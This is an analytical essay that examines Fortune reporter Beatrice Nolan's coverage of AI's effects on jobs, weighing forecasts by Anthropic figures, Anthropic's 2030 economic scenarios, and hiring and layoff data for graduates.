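# Beatrice Nolan's reporting on AI's effects on jobs and the economy

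## Beatrice Nolan and her coverage of AI and work

Beatrice Nolan is a senior AI reporter at Fortune, the American business magazine, and works from its London office. She covers artificial intelligence, its effects on work, industry and culture, and the companies that build it, especially Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to her Fortune author page, *Beatrice Nolan*, she also co-writes the magazine's Eye on AI newsletter and co-hosts the video show Fortune AI Weekly with Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor. She previously reported on technology for Business Insider.

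Jobs are a fairly small part of what Nolan writes about. Fortune lists fifteen articles under her name between 7 September and 1 October 2026, and going by the headlines, only one is about the future of work. The others cover topics such as AI agents breaking into websites, Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and regulation. Earlier in the year she also wrote for Fortune about fears of a bubble in AI investment. But since the spring of 2025 she has returned repeatedly to whether AI is taking office jobs, and her articles contain three answers that are hard to reconcile: that AI will take much office work within about five years, that it is already closing off jobs for beginners, and that there is no sign of disruption in the jobs data so far.

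Her main articles on the subject, by date:

- 1 May 2025: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's pick, in Fortune, of a job that may survive automation.
- 5 June 2025: *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, on a forecast by two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- 17 June 2025: a Fortune piece on the design-software company Canva, whose cofounder wanted to hire "AI natives" and university dropouts.
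- 8 August 2025: *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads*, on layoffs and graduates.
- 15 August 2025: *AI is gutting the next generation of talent*, on the loss of junior roles.
- 2 October 2025: *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us*, on a study of US jobs data by researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution.
- 9 to 12 December 2025: three reports from a Fortune conference, where executives discussed factory robots, managers' busywork and creative workers who direct AI agents.
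- 24 and 29 January 2026: two Fortune pieces on programmers, the second about engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who said AI now writes all their code.
- 18 May 2026: a Fortune piece on founders who work alone and use AI to do the work of a team.
- 9 June 2026: a Fortune newsletter on proposals to give Americans an equity stake in AI.
- 9 July 2026: a Fortune newsletter on Amazon's chief technology officer and his advice to software developers.
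- 10 September 2026: *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, on the company's economic scenarios.

### News stories, features and newsletters

Nolan includes more of her own judgment in some articles than in others, depending a good deal on their form. Her June 2025 story about Anthropic's researchers is a short news item that draws on a podcast interview and is made up mostly of quotations. She sets other people's remarks beside the forecast and occasionally adds her own assessment, such as that most companies seem intent on using AI to shrink their office staff. In the same sentence, she gives the counterexample of Klarna, a payments company that had retreated from aggressive use of AI because of worries about quality.

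For her feature article of 15 August 2025, Nolan interviewed a computer science graduate who had applied for more than 2,500 jobs, three business-school academics, and senior partners at Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey. Much of the judgment in such an article lies in choosing whom to interview and whose story to put first. One graduate's search shows what a bad job market is like for the person in it, but it can't show how many others are in the same position, or why.

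Nolan writes her newsletters in the first person. Writing about the Yale study, she called its conclusion not "altogether shocking", pointed out that computers took nearly ten years to become common in offices, and ended without saying whether AI resembles the computer or a new industrial revolution. She also reported that executives had told her they were taking a "wait and see" approach to hiring while they found out whether AI delivers. This is useful, but she gave no names or numbers, so a reader can't tell how common the attitude is.

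The newsletters are the best place to look for Nolan's own views. Her news stories also contain opinion, but it is harder to spot without an "I". For example, she worded the same figure differently in two pieces a week apart. It came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm also tallies announced job cuts in the United States. On 8 August, Nolan wrote that AI adoption was "directly linked" to more than 10,000 cuts in the first seven months of 2025, and that the firm ranked AI among the top five causes. On 15 August, she wrote that AI was "cited as a reason" for the same cuts and was among the top five *stated* causes. The second wording is safer because an employer's explanation can be wrong.

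The headline on Nolan's 8 August story makes a stronger claim than the story itself. In the headline, "AI-driven layoffs" are shrinking the market for graduates, as if the cause were settled. Near the end of the story, Nolan wrote that the American economy was slowing at the same time, which made the effects of AI difficult to separate from larger market forces.

### Forecasts, employers' statements and measurements

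Her articles mix three sorts of claim, often within a few paragraphs, and each needs a different test.

A forecast is easiest to check when it has a number and a deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave both in May 2025 when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If unemployment is still in single digits in mid-2030 and entry-level office jobs are about as plentiful as before, his forecast will not have come true, although he said only that these things could happen. Other forecasts have a deadline but no number. Nolan quoted the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a drop in white-collar workers within five years was "almost guaranteed", but Douglas didn't say how large the drop would be, so an ordinary recession that cut office employment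 by 1% would arguably fulfill his forecast.

Scenarios are similar to forecasts but looser. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online tool that accompanies a technical report, lets readers enter their own expectations about what AI will be able to do and shows them the economy those expectations imply. Low unemployment in 2030 alone would not refute such a model, because AI would also have to have reached the assumed abilities without the economy changing as the model predicted.

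Employers' statements describe the present, and they usually combine what a company is doing with why. Nolan opened the 8 August story with a 2025 memo in which Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff there would be no new hires for work AI can do. Hiring records can test what a company says it is doing, and in October Nolan reported that Shopify was taking on more interns that year. This doesn't contradict the memo, since interns aren't permanent staff and the memo leaves room for work AI can't do, but it makes Shopify a weaker example of a company closed to new workers than it had seemed in August.

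A company's reason for cutting jobs is harder to test. A company that blames AI may be trying to make cuts caused by poor sales look better. Its explanation would be less credible if it later hired people to do the same work, or if similar companies that use little AI cut jobs just as deeply.

Challenger's figure of 10,000 counts *attributed layoffs*, job cuts for which the employer named AI as a reason. As a measure of job cuts caused by AI, the figure will be too high if employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and too low if they prefer not to mention it. I know of no way to tell from the tally alone which error is larger.

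*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a Brookings article by the researchers who conducted the Yale study, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. The researchers looked for this decline in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and did not find it. Better data could still prove them wrong about those months. They warned that their sample was small, so a larger one might reveal a decline they missed, or a better measure of risk might sort occupations differently. A decline that began in 2027 would make their finding outdated but would not show that it was wrong about the period they studied.

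### The terms

*White-collar work*, or *knowledge work*, is office work done mainly with information, in fields such as law, finance, consulting and programming. By the definition Nolan gives, an *entry-level job* requires no more than one year of full-time experience and provides training. She also found employers asking for years of experience in posts they advertised as entry-level. Those posts don't meet the definition, so counting entry-level jobs by their label can give a different total from counting them by their requirements.

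*Exposure* can mean either the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or the share that it is observed doing. In the Fortune article *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, Nolan's colleague Angelo (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that actual use is only a fraction of what the tools can do. An occupation can therefore be highly exposed in the first sense even if little about the work has changed. Nolan named finance and professional services among the industries with higher exposure but didn't specify which sense she meant.

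*Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a person, and *augmentation* means that it helps a person do it. Software that takes over a junior analyst's work of cleaning a data set is automation. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was describing augmentation when it said in Nolan's coverage that AI tools were a way "to multiply how new hires can contribute to a team". Augmentation can still reduce employment. If AI lets one programmer do the work of two, the employer may want fewer programmers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a similar prediction. According to Nolan, he thinks people are more likely to lose their jobs to a colleague who uses AI than to AI alone.

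The *occupational mix* is the share of workers in each occupation. It changes if programmers go from 5% of workers to 4%, but not if every occupation shrinks by a tenth, even though many people would then be out of work.

### How hiring can fall without layoffs

A firm can shrink without layoffs by hiring fewer people than leave. Much of the argument over graduates depends on this, though talk of "layoffs" tends to obscure it. A firm with 1,000 employees might lose 100 each year to retirement or other jobs and hire 100 graduates to replace them. If it hires only 50 one year, it ends that year with 950 people without having dismissed anyone, and 50 graduates who would once have started there are looking elsewhere. After five such years, the firm has 750 employees, still without a single dismissal.

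Challenger's tally would not include this firm's reduction unless the firm announced it as a job cut. The firm's existing staff might not notice much either. The change would show up in the firm's job advertisements and, if other firms were doing the same, in unemployment among recent graduates. The occupational mix would change slowly, because the firm loses only 5% of its staff in the first year and because the measure counts only people with jobs, which excludes graduates who find no work.

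Something similar has been happening in the United States. Entrepreneur's *‘Low Hire, Low Fire’* described employers who hire fewer people and keep the ones they have. Citing the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, it reported that job openings were below their pre-pandemic level while layoffs remained rare. But the arithmetic doesn't show the cause. The invented firm ends the year at 950 if AI has taken over its junior work, if its managers are waiting to see what AI turns out to be good for, or if tariffs have made them nervous. Economists mostly gave that last explanation for the hiring slowdown that Nolan reported in August 2025.

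## The forecast that AI will take much office work within five years

In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. In one future he thought quite possible, cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. According to the article, he and others expect employers to stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole pieces of work by themselves.

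Losing half of entry-level office jobs probably wouldn't be enough to raise unemployment to 20%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), puts normal American unemployment at 3.8%. Reaching 10% would therefore mean about 6 more workers in every 100 out of work, and reaching 20% about 16 more. If they all came from the lost half of entry-level office jobs and none found other work, entry-level office jobs would have to make up about 12% of all jobs today for unemployment to reach 10%, and about 32% for it to reach 20%. The paper counts 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations, so about half of those jobs would have to be entry-level for unemployment to reach 20%, which seems far too many. Reaching 20% would probably also take deep cuts among experienced staff, or a slump that spread to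 other industries.

Chris Morris covered the warning for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (2025) and gave both numbers. Nolan wrote about the warning eight days later, on 5 June, and cited Amodei's interview with CNN instead of the one with Axios. She reported that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs within five years but gave no unemployment figure, although Duffy, who covered the same interview for CNN, had reported unemployment of up to 20% and credited Axios. Nolan's version is therefore milder and arguably easier to defend.

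On CNN, Amodei also explained why beginners would be hit first. According to a summary of the interview on the website of the broadcaster KRDO, he said that their jobs involve summarizing documents, turning sources into reports and writing code, and that AI was already "as good as a smart college student" at these tasks.

### What Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken said

Amodei is a supporting figure in Nolan's June article, which is mainly about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. The article's central quotation is wrong. Nolan has Douglas forecast a fall in employment, "a drop in white-collar workers", within five years. In the transcript published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says "a drop-in white collar worker", and Metacast's separate transcript, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, also has "drop-in". Douglas was forecasting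 an AI system that an employer can put into an office job much as it would a new hire.

A mild recession could fulfill the forecast Nolan printed, but Douglas's forecast will fail if, by mid-2030, no employer can get a system that does an office job from start to finish. His forecast is bolder about the technology but doesn't include the number of people who would lose their jobs.

The article's headline refers to AI that "could wipe out white collar jobs", which goes further than either version, because a drop can be small and an employer might use a drop-in worker alongside its staff. Still, Douglas was concerned with job losses. Later in the interview, he asked listeners to imagine a world in which "people have lost their jobs".

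He and Bricken argue that today's training methods are good enough to automate office work if developers have enough of the right data. Office salaries total so much that collecting the data is worthwhile, even if developers have to teach the model each task separately. They therefore expect AI to take over office tasks within about five years, even if research stalls. In their view, robotics and biology will come later because models get good at software by default. People will lose their jobs before AI has brought them new medicines or abundant goods, and the years in between will be the "pretty terrible decade".

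Nolan's article quotes Bricken as saying "we should expect to see them automated" just after a sentence about white-collar work. In the transcript, "them" means "white collar job tasks", so his claim was narrower than it looks in the article. A job that loses half its tasks may survive in a different form.

Douglas also stopped short of flatly predicting the terrible decade. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken had described a "really dystopian future" in which AI does everything except physical work, and people wearing earphones and smart glasses follow its instructions. Douglas replied that this would last only about ten years, but that those years would be terrible. He wanted governments to measure whether the world was heading that way, and to invest in robotics and biology to shorten that period. Nolan kept some of this doubt in the body of her article, writing that people "may be in for"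 such a decade, but the headline says the researchers "predict" it.

### How well their argument holds up

Patel disagreed with his guests about what current methods can do. He set out his view in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), published three days before Nolan's article, which doesn't mention it. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at simple chores such as tidying transcripts. The bigger problem was that a model forgets his corrections when the session ends, so it doesn't improve the way a human editor does over months of learning what he and his audience like. He argued that more data wouldn't fix this, and that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

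This rebuttal offers little comfort. A quarter of office workers, by Anthropic's broad count, would be about 16% of all American workers. Patel also gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, only two years after Douglas's deadline. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, while he understood Douglas and Bricken to expect this sort of thing by the end of 2026.

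AI research hasn't stalled since then, so nobody can check what would have happened if it had, but one can check whether better models have become useful across office work. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, a company that handles business cards and invoices, told Nolan in September 2026 that he thought they mostly hadn't. He said that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had yet to build a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. This is an informed opinion, since Ramp's index tracks spending, not productivity, but it fits Patel's view better than Douglas's.

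Bricken's claim that the data is "sufficiently easy to collect" is most convincing for programming, where huge amounts of code are public and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. Much other office work leaves only private records, and success is harder to judge. Pressed by Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Douglas talked about training on "every screen in America" and conceded that a lot depends on how much of that data companies can get. He also said that tax work had no standard test like the one for software engineering.

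Even if AI can do the work, employers still have to decide to use it, and five years is not long for that. Competition might hurry them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, notes that the more alarmed people in this debate expect firms built around AI to put pressure on the rest and so speed up layoffs. But adoption was still low in late 2025, when 18% of American firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite. Because those firms used it for few of their tasks, the economists assumed that by mid-2026 people were using AI for only about 10% of the work it could help with. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects the technology to improve very fast but to spread "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Nolan's September newsletter.

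Douglas doubted that robotics must lag. Bricken had brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easy for machines and opening a door is hard, while the reverse is true for people. Douglas called the paradox "a little bit fake". He thought robots are behind mainly because the internet is full of code but has no comparable record of how people move, and that with such a record robotics would advance about as fast as software. If the prospect of profit will lead developers to get the data they need for office work, it could do the same for physical work, and the terrible decade might be much shorter. Biology is harder to speed up because, as Douglas pointed out, cells take time to grow however fast the computers are.

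Patel's other objection was that the decade might not be terrible for most people. If AI made office work abundant, he said, the average person's wages could rise, because people would supply the physical work that AI needs and can't do. Douglas didn't answer him and went on to describe how good the world would be a decade or two later. Nolan left out the objection and printed Douglas's remarks from before and after it back to back.

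### Jensen Huang's reply, and Amodei's changes of emphasis

Nolan's June article gives Jensen Huang's opposing view that workers are more likely to lose their jobs to a colleague with AI than to AI itself. Huang's own words were less guarded than her paraphrase. In the transcript from the Milken Institute (2025), he called it "unquestionable" that people would lose their jobs to "somebody who uses AI", and added that some jobs would be lost and some created. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang had said this at a conference earlier in May, before Amodei's warning appeared, so it wasn't originally a reply to Amodei.

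Huang's answer to Amodei has an obvious gap, because a job is lost just as surely when a colleague using AI takes over the work as when AI does it alone. His optimism depends on new jobs, and he has become more confident about those. He first predicted "some" new jobs, then "many" in a later response to Amodei covered by Windows Central's *Everybody's jobs will be affected*. By April 2026 he was telling an interviewer that more people would be working at the end of this industrial revolution than at the beginning (Fortune, 2026). He gave no date for the end, so a decade of job losses before then wouldn't prove him wrong.

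Amodei moved toward this view in 2026 and then away from it. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, traces the changes. In a January essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might leave a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will grow to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use may increase its total use.

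Whether higher productivity saves jobs depends on how much demand grows. A law firm with 100 lawyers who each become ten times as productive still needs all 100 if clients want ten times as much legal work, but only 30 if they want three times as much. Amodei soon moved away from the hopeful version, arguing in June that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. A year earlier he had suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue.

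It is unclear which of these statements is now his forecast. His original window opened in May 2026 and runs into 2030. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in unemployment from AI.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published a model showing what would have to happen for unemployment to rise that far. The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In the example of a nurse from Anthropic's online tool, AI may chart vital signs by itself and help draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. AI may also create new tasks for the nurse, such as reviewing a care plan it has proposed.

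For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues assumed how much of the economy's work AI can do by 2030 and how much of that work people use it for. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 50% of all work and people use it for 60% of that, so it affects 30% of the economy's tasks. The share is 4% in the modest scenario and 12% in the substantial one. They also assumed how much faster the work gets done, how often AI works without a person, and how many new tasks appear. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, handles 90% of them alone, and creates no new ones.

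In the model, knowledge workers whose tasks AI has taken over must look for jobs elsewhere, and it takes a programmer a long time to become an electrician. Unemployment rises when offices cut workers faster than other occupations hire them.

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Share of income going to owners of capital | 40.0% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
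| Knowledge-work jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the last column reaches Amodei's range of 10–20%, and it falls near the lower end. If employers are slow to cut wages, they lay off more people instead, and the extreme scenario gives up to 15.2%. His own company's economists reached his range only by assuming that AI takes on almost half of today's knowledge work. They can't test his claim about half of entry-level jobs, because their model doesn't separate beginners from other workers.

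Nolan's newsletter could give readers a more drastic idea of the extreme scenario than the technical report does. Nolan wrote that in this scenario AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task and "does almost all of it autonomously", which is close to the wording of Anthropic's tool. In the technical report, "almost all" applies to the tasks people give to AI, which make up only about half of knowledge work.

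The extreme scenario partly supports both Patel and Douglas. Pay in knowledge work ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 33.6% higher. Workers' total income is almost the same as without AI, and the owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. The Chinese journalist 葛 (2026) reported in *程序员转行电工？* that 13 to 14 of every 100 workers lose their place in knowledge work in this scenario. By 2030, about 5 of them have found a different kind of job and about 8 haven't.

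The model's biggest omission, and the one Nolan highlighted, is the effect of job losses on demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work, so the model's unemployment figure for the extreme scenario could be too low. The economists also left out recessions, financial crises, government responses and rapid progress in robotics. Robotics matters a great deal for the 33.6% figure, because capable robots would compete with the workers whose pay is supposed to rise. Some of the economists who read a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and Anthropic lists that criticism as unresolved.

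Korinek and colleagues don't say which of their three scenarios is most likely. They write that the scenarios "are not predictions", attach no probabilities to them and say that none can be ruled out yet. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects the public's guesses, and the economists don't endorse it.

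### Nolan's own assessment

In the same newsletter, Nolan asked whether the economy was heading for abundance or for "a slower, stranger version of the internet age", and answered that for now the data seemed to point to the latter. The tone is very different from that of her June 2025 article, though she was judging the current pace of change and didn't rule out a faster one later.

She based part of her case on an essay by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year. Moll thinks growth that fast would require five conditions to be met at once, including far faster adoption than any earlier technology and enough demand to absorb the extra output. He suspects that people inside AI companies generalize from their own industry to the whole economy.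 Moll was also one of the economists who commented on Anthropic's draft.

The rest was data from Ramp. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. This supports her view that adoption is slow, although one month is a short period and the figure doesn't measure how much each business uses AI. Her point about spending is weaker. Monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7% among the heaviest spenders, but the price of AI had fallen by 41% since March, so a company could easily have used more AI and paid less. Kharazian told her that companies' use was increasing.

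A slow 2026 also can't distinguish between the three scenarios, because Korinek and colleagues start them all from the same point and they diverge almost entirely after 2027. Brown (2026) reported in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that Korinek told Axios the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading.

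## The case that AI is already closing entry-level jobs

In August 2025, Nolan published three articles in nine days about employers who were giving AI the work that beginners used to do. According to the articles, new graduates in office jobs collect data, transcribe it and make basic charts while they learn how the organization works, and AI can now do much of this work. Their jobs are also an easy place to save money because an employer can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody. Tristan Botelho, who teaches organizational behavior at Yale School of Management, told Nolan he had heard many managers say things like "We can reduce our entry-level headcount."

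The claim that AI is already closing entry-level jobs can be checked against hiring records because it is about the present, unlike Amodei's warning about the next five years. In October 2025, Nolan wrote that there was "no denying" AI was better at the tasks entry-level workers typically do, but in the same newsletter she doubted that this was keeping graduates out of work.

### What employers say they are doing

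Shopify's rule against new hires for work AI can do is the bluntest policy in Nolan's articles. It covers experienced applicants too, but beginners lose most from it if AI is best at beginners' tasks. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, uses "AI fluency" to decide whom to hire and promote. That needn't shut out the young, since a recent graduate may know the tools better than someone 20 years out of college. In June, Nolan had written that companies like these two were "slashing hiring" for roles AI can handle, but she gave no hiring figures for either.

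*AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) describes thousands of AI agents at McKinsey, the consulting firm, that "support consultants" by building slide decks, summarizing research and checking the logic of arguments. The next day, Nolan wrote that the agents were often picking up tasks that junior workers used to do. Both descriptions can be true, but only the second suggests that McKinsey needs fewer juniors, and she didn't report how many it was hiring. McKinsey earns about 40% of its revenue from advising on AI and related technologies, so its use of agents also advertises its services.

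Rob Levin, a senior partner there, gave Nolan a more concrete example. An unnamed healthcare company had replaced a 10-person software team with units of three: a product owner, an engineer who is good at prompting AI coding tools, and a systems architect. None of these is an obvious job for a beginner. It is unclear how many jobs were lost. Near the top of the article, Nolan describes a single unit replacing the team, which would mean seven fewer people. Later she reports Levin referring to "units", and three units would employ nine people, only one fewer than before.

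Klarna, the payments company that Nolan offered as a counterexample, retreated from AI less than her half-sentence implies. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had shed more than a thousand employees, gone a year without hiring, and said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Then its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had produced "lower quality", and promised that customers could always reach a person. But at that point the new recruits were two freelancers. A spokesperson said Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, so a graduate's prospects of a permanent job there had barely changed.

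These companies attract attention partly because they are unusual. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that a survey of Goldman Sachs's investment bankers found only 11% of their clients were actively cutting jobs because of AI. But a client could have stopped hiring graduates without cutting any jobs, so the survey doesn't show whether AI is closing entry-level jobs.

### Executives who expect jobs to change

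Nolan heard a more hopeful account from executives on stage in December 2025 at Fortune Brainstorm AI, a Fortune magazine conference in San Francisco. She covered managers for Fortune (2025), creative and sales staff in *Creative workers won’t be replaced by AI* (Nolan, 2025), and factories in *Physical AI robots will automate ‘large sections’ of factory work* (Nolan, 2025). Many of the executives work for companies that sell AI tools or help customers install them.

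| Speaker | What the company sells | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Xu, Salesforce | Business software, including AI agents | Workers will become "directors" who set goals and delegate them to AI |
| Elisabeth Zornes, Autodesk | Design and engineering software | AI will take lower-level tasks and leave people more creative projects |
| Ami Palan, Accenture Song | Consulting and marketing services | Companies must change their culture and organization to benefit from agents |
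| Danielle Perszyk, Amazon | Retail, cloud computing and AI | Agents could take over administrative tasks and free managers for strategy |
| Aashna Kircher, Workday | Software for personnel and finance departments | Managers will act more as coaches |
| Toby Roberts, Zillow | Property listings and related services | Managers could oversee larger teams |
| Kate Niederhoffer, BetterUp | Coaching for employees | Staff think less of managers who use AI for praise or feedback |
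| Stefano Corazza, Canva | Design software | More AI makes a manager's personal attention more valuable |
| Rene Haas, Arm | Licenses for its chip designs | Robots will replace "a large set of factory workers" |

A company that sells AI to employers has good reason to say it will help their staff, who might otherwise resist it. The speakers may still be right, but some of what they described would mean fewer jobs. If managers go from teams of 10 to teams of 20, a department of 100 people needs five managers instead of ten. Xu's company, Salesforce, had already cut thousands of customer-service jobs in favor of AI agents, according to Fortune. Nolan also reported from the conference for Fortune that Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, had an AI help desk handling 80% of its employees' support tickets, and answering such tickets is a common first job in IT.

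One of Xu's points could favor beginners. She expected AI to lift the bottom half of performers in a role into the top half, presumably meaning that AI helps weaker workers most, since the whole bottom half can't move up at once. If so, AI makes inexperienced employees more worth hiring than before. Nolan herself raised the opposite worry, that if agents do the entry-level work, companies may hire fewer people and younger workers may lose chances to learn.

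Haas predicted the outright replacement of factory workers within the next five years, which the headline changed to "the next decade", so he doesn't belong with the optimists. Because his forecast was about factories, it has little bearing on whether a graduate can find an office job today. His company, Arm, would also gain from a boom in robots, which need processors.

### The figures in Nolan's August 2025 articles

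Challenger counted more than 806,000 job cuts announced by American employers in the first seven months of 2025. Employers cited AI as the reason for just over 10,000 of them, or about 1.2%. AI could rank among the top five causes, as Nolan reported, because a few other causes accounted for nearly all the cuts. But the summary above her 8 August article calls AI "a major driver" of cuts, which is hard to reconcile with such a small share.

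Nolan's wording a week later, "cited as a reason", describes Challenger's tally more accurately than "directly linked", but she still used the tally to support too much. She introduced it by saying that studies increasingly point to AI as one driver of the shrinking job market. The tally isn't a study of causes, and its total doesn't separate entry-level workers from others.

The best evidence in the two articles comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It found that the 15 largest tech companies had cut their hiring of new graduates by more than half since 2019, and that graduates had gone from 15% of hires to 7%. If both figures cover the same companies and years, and the drop was only a little over half, these companies were hiring about as many people in total as in 2019, but far fewer graduates. The falling share supports Nolan's view better than the drop in graduate hiring does,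 because an ordinary hiring slump would have hurt experienced applicants as well.

The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because it begins three years before ChatGPT came out and its two endpoints can't show how much of the decline had already happened by then. Nolan wrote that true entry-level jobs had been disappearing "for some time" and that AI was accelerating the trend. That is more careful than her headline, *AI is gutting the next generation of talent*, which presents AI as the cause.

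The rest of that headline, that in tech "job openings for new grads have already been halved", is wrong about the data. SignalFire counted people hired, not openings, and only at 15 companies. The two counts can differ because a company can hire several graduates through one advertisement, and some advertised jobs may go unfilled. Smaller tech firms might also have hired some of the graduates the giants turned away.

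Handshake, a careers platform for young people, reported that postings for entry-level corporate jobs had fallen by about 15% in a year. That is a serious decline, but it is far less than half, and the figure covers only one platform.

The internship figures come from the National Association of Colleges and Employers. In 2023–24, 62% of interns received a full-time offer and fewer than 51% became permanent employees, the lowest rate in more than five years. Close to one in five interns with an offer therefore seem to have turned it down, so the share who became employees depends partly on what interns wanted. Employers made these offers within two years of ChatGPT's release, so AI had little time to change their plans.

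Unemployment among recent graduates reached an estimated 6% in the year to May 2025, compared with about 4% for the whole country. For college-educated Americans aged 22 to 27, it was 5.8% in March, the highest in four years, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Graduate unemployment was at least that high during the pandemic four years earlier, without AI.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, said unemployment among tech workers aged 20 to 30 had risen much more since January than among tech workers in general or other young people. A downturn in tech or in youth employment wouldn't fully explain that difference. Nolan gave the increase as "roughly 3%", which probably means three percentage points, since a 3% rise would only take a rate of 5% to 5.15%.

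Nolan allowed for tariffs and the slowing economy in the 8 August article. She also cited an Oxford Economics estimate that 85% of the recent rise in unemployment came from new entrants who couldn't find work. One would expect this whenever employers stop hiring but keep their staff, whatever their reason.

### Who will train the next experts

Nolan's 15 August feature opens with the job search of Kenneth Kang, a graduate from Portland, Oregon, who got 10 interviews from more than 2,500 applications. Employers wanted years of experience even for entry-level posts, so he and some other graduates started doing cheap tech consulting to build up their résumés. After searching for more than ten months, he found a job at Adidas, where he had been an intern.

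Employers may eventually run short of experienced people if few of them are willing to hire beginners. Botelho told Nolan that firms cutting entry-level jobs might miss out on their future managers and executives. Stella Pachidi, who lectures on technology and work at King's Business School in London, expected "big skills gaps" and thought companies were considering only current savings.

Training a beginner costs a firm money now and pays off years later, when the beginner may have left for a competitor. Each firm therefore does better by hiring people whom other firms have trained. If every firm does this, no one trains the workers they all want to hire, and no single firm can fix the problem by training more beginners itself.

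Nick South, a senior partner at Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on reorganizing around AI, told Nolan that many executives were worried about this. But he considered the disruption "short-term" and expected AI to create new jobs in the long run. He didn't say how long the disruption would last, and he acknowledged that it would be very hard on the people caught in it.

His own forecast makes the problem look worse. A week earlier, Nolan had quoted him as saying that jobs at the bottom would go first, while the layer of people who direct AI agents would need to be "bigger than it is today". Those people will need judgment about the work they supervise, and until now most have gained it by doing that work as juniors. If companies cut those junior jobs, they would lose their main way of training supervisors when they need more of them.

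Whether South or Botelho is right depends a lot on how AI develops. If it can soon do experienced people's work too, companies won't need the experts they failed to train, though the people who missed out on that training will still be worse off. If it stays at the level of a decent junior, a shortage of experienced staff should push up their pay until training beginners is worthwhile again, but that could take a decade. The worst case for companies is that AI replaces beginners for many years but never their managers. Nobody can measure the shortage yet, because a graduate who wasn't hired in 2025 probably wouldn't have become a manager until the 2030s.

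### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Nolan's 2026 articles have moved away from employers' hiring. The two closest to that subject are her January piece on engineers at AI companies and her May piece on founders who work alone. A founder who never hires a first employee also means one less possible job for a beginner, but layoff counts can't include it.

Her colleague Nick Lichtenberg reported newer layoff figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Challenger's monthly figures for 2026 ranged from a record 38,579 cuts that employers blamed on AI in May, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month, to 1,265 in October, the lowest number of the year.

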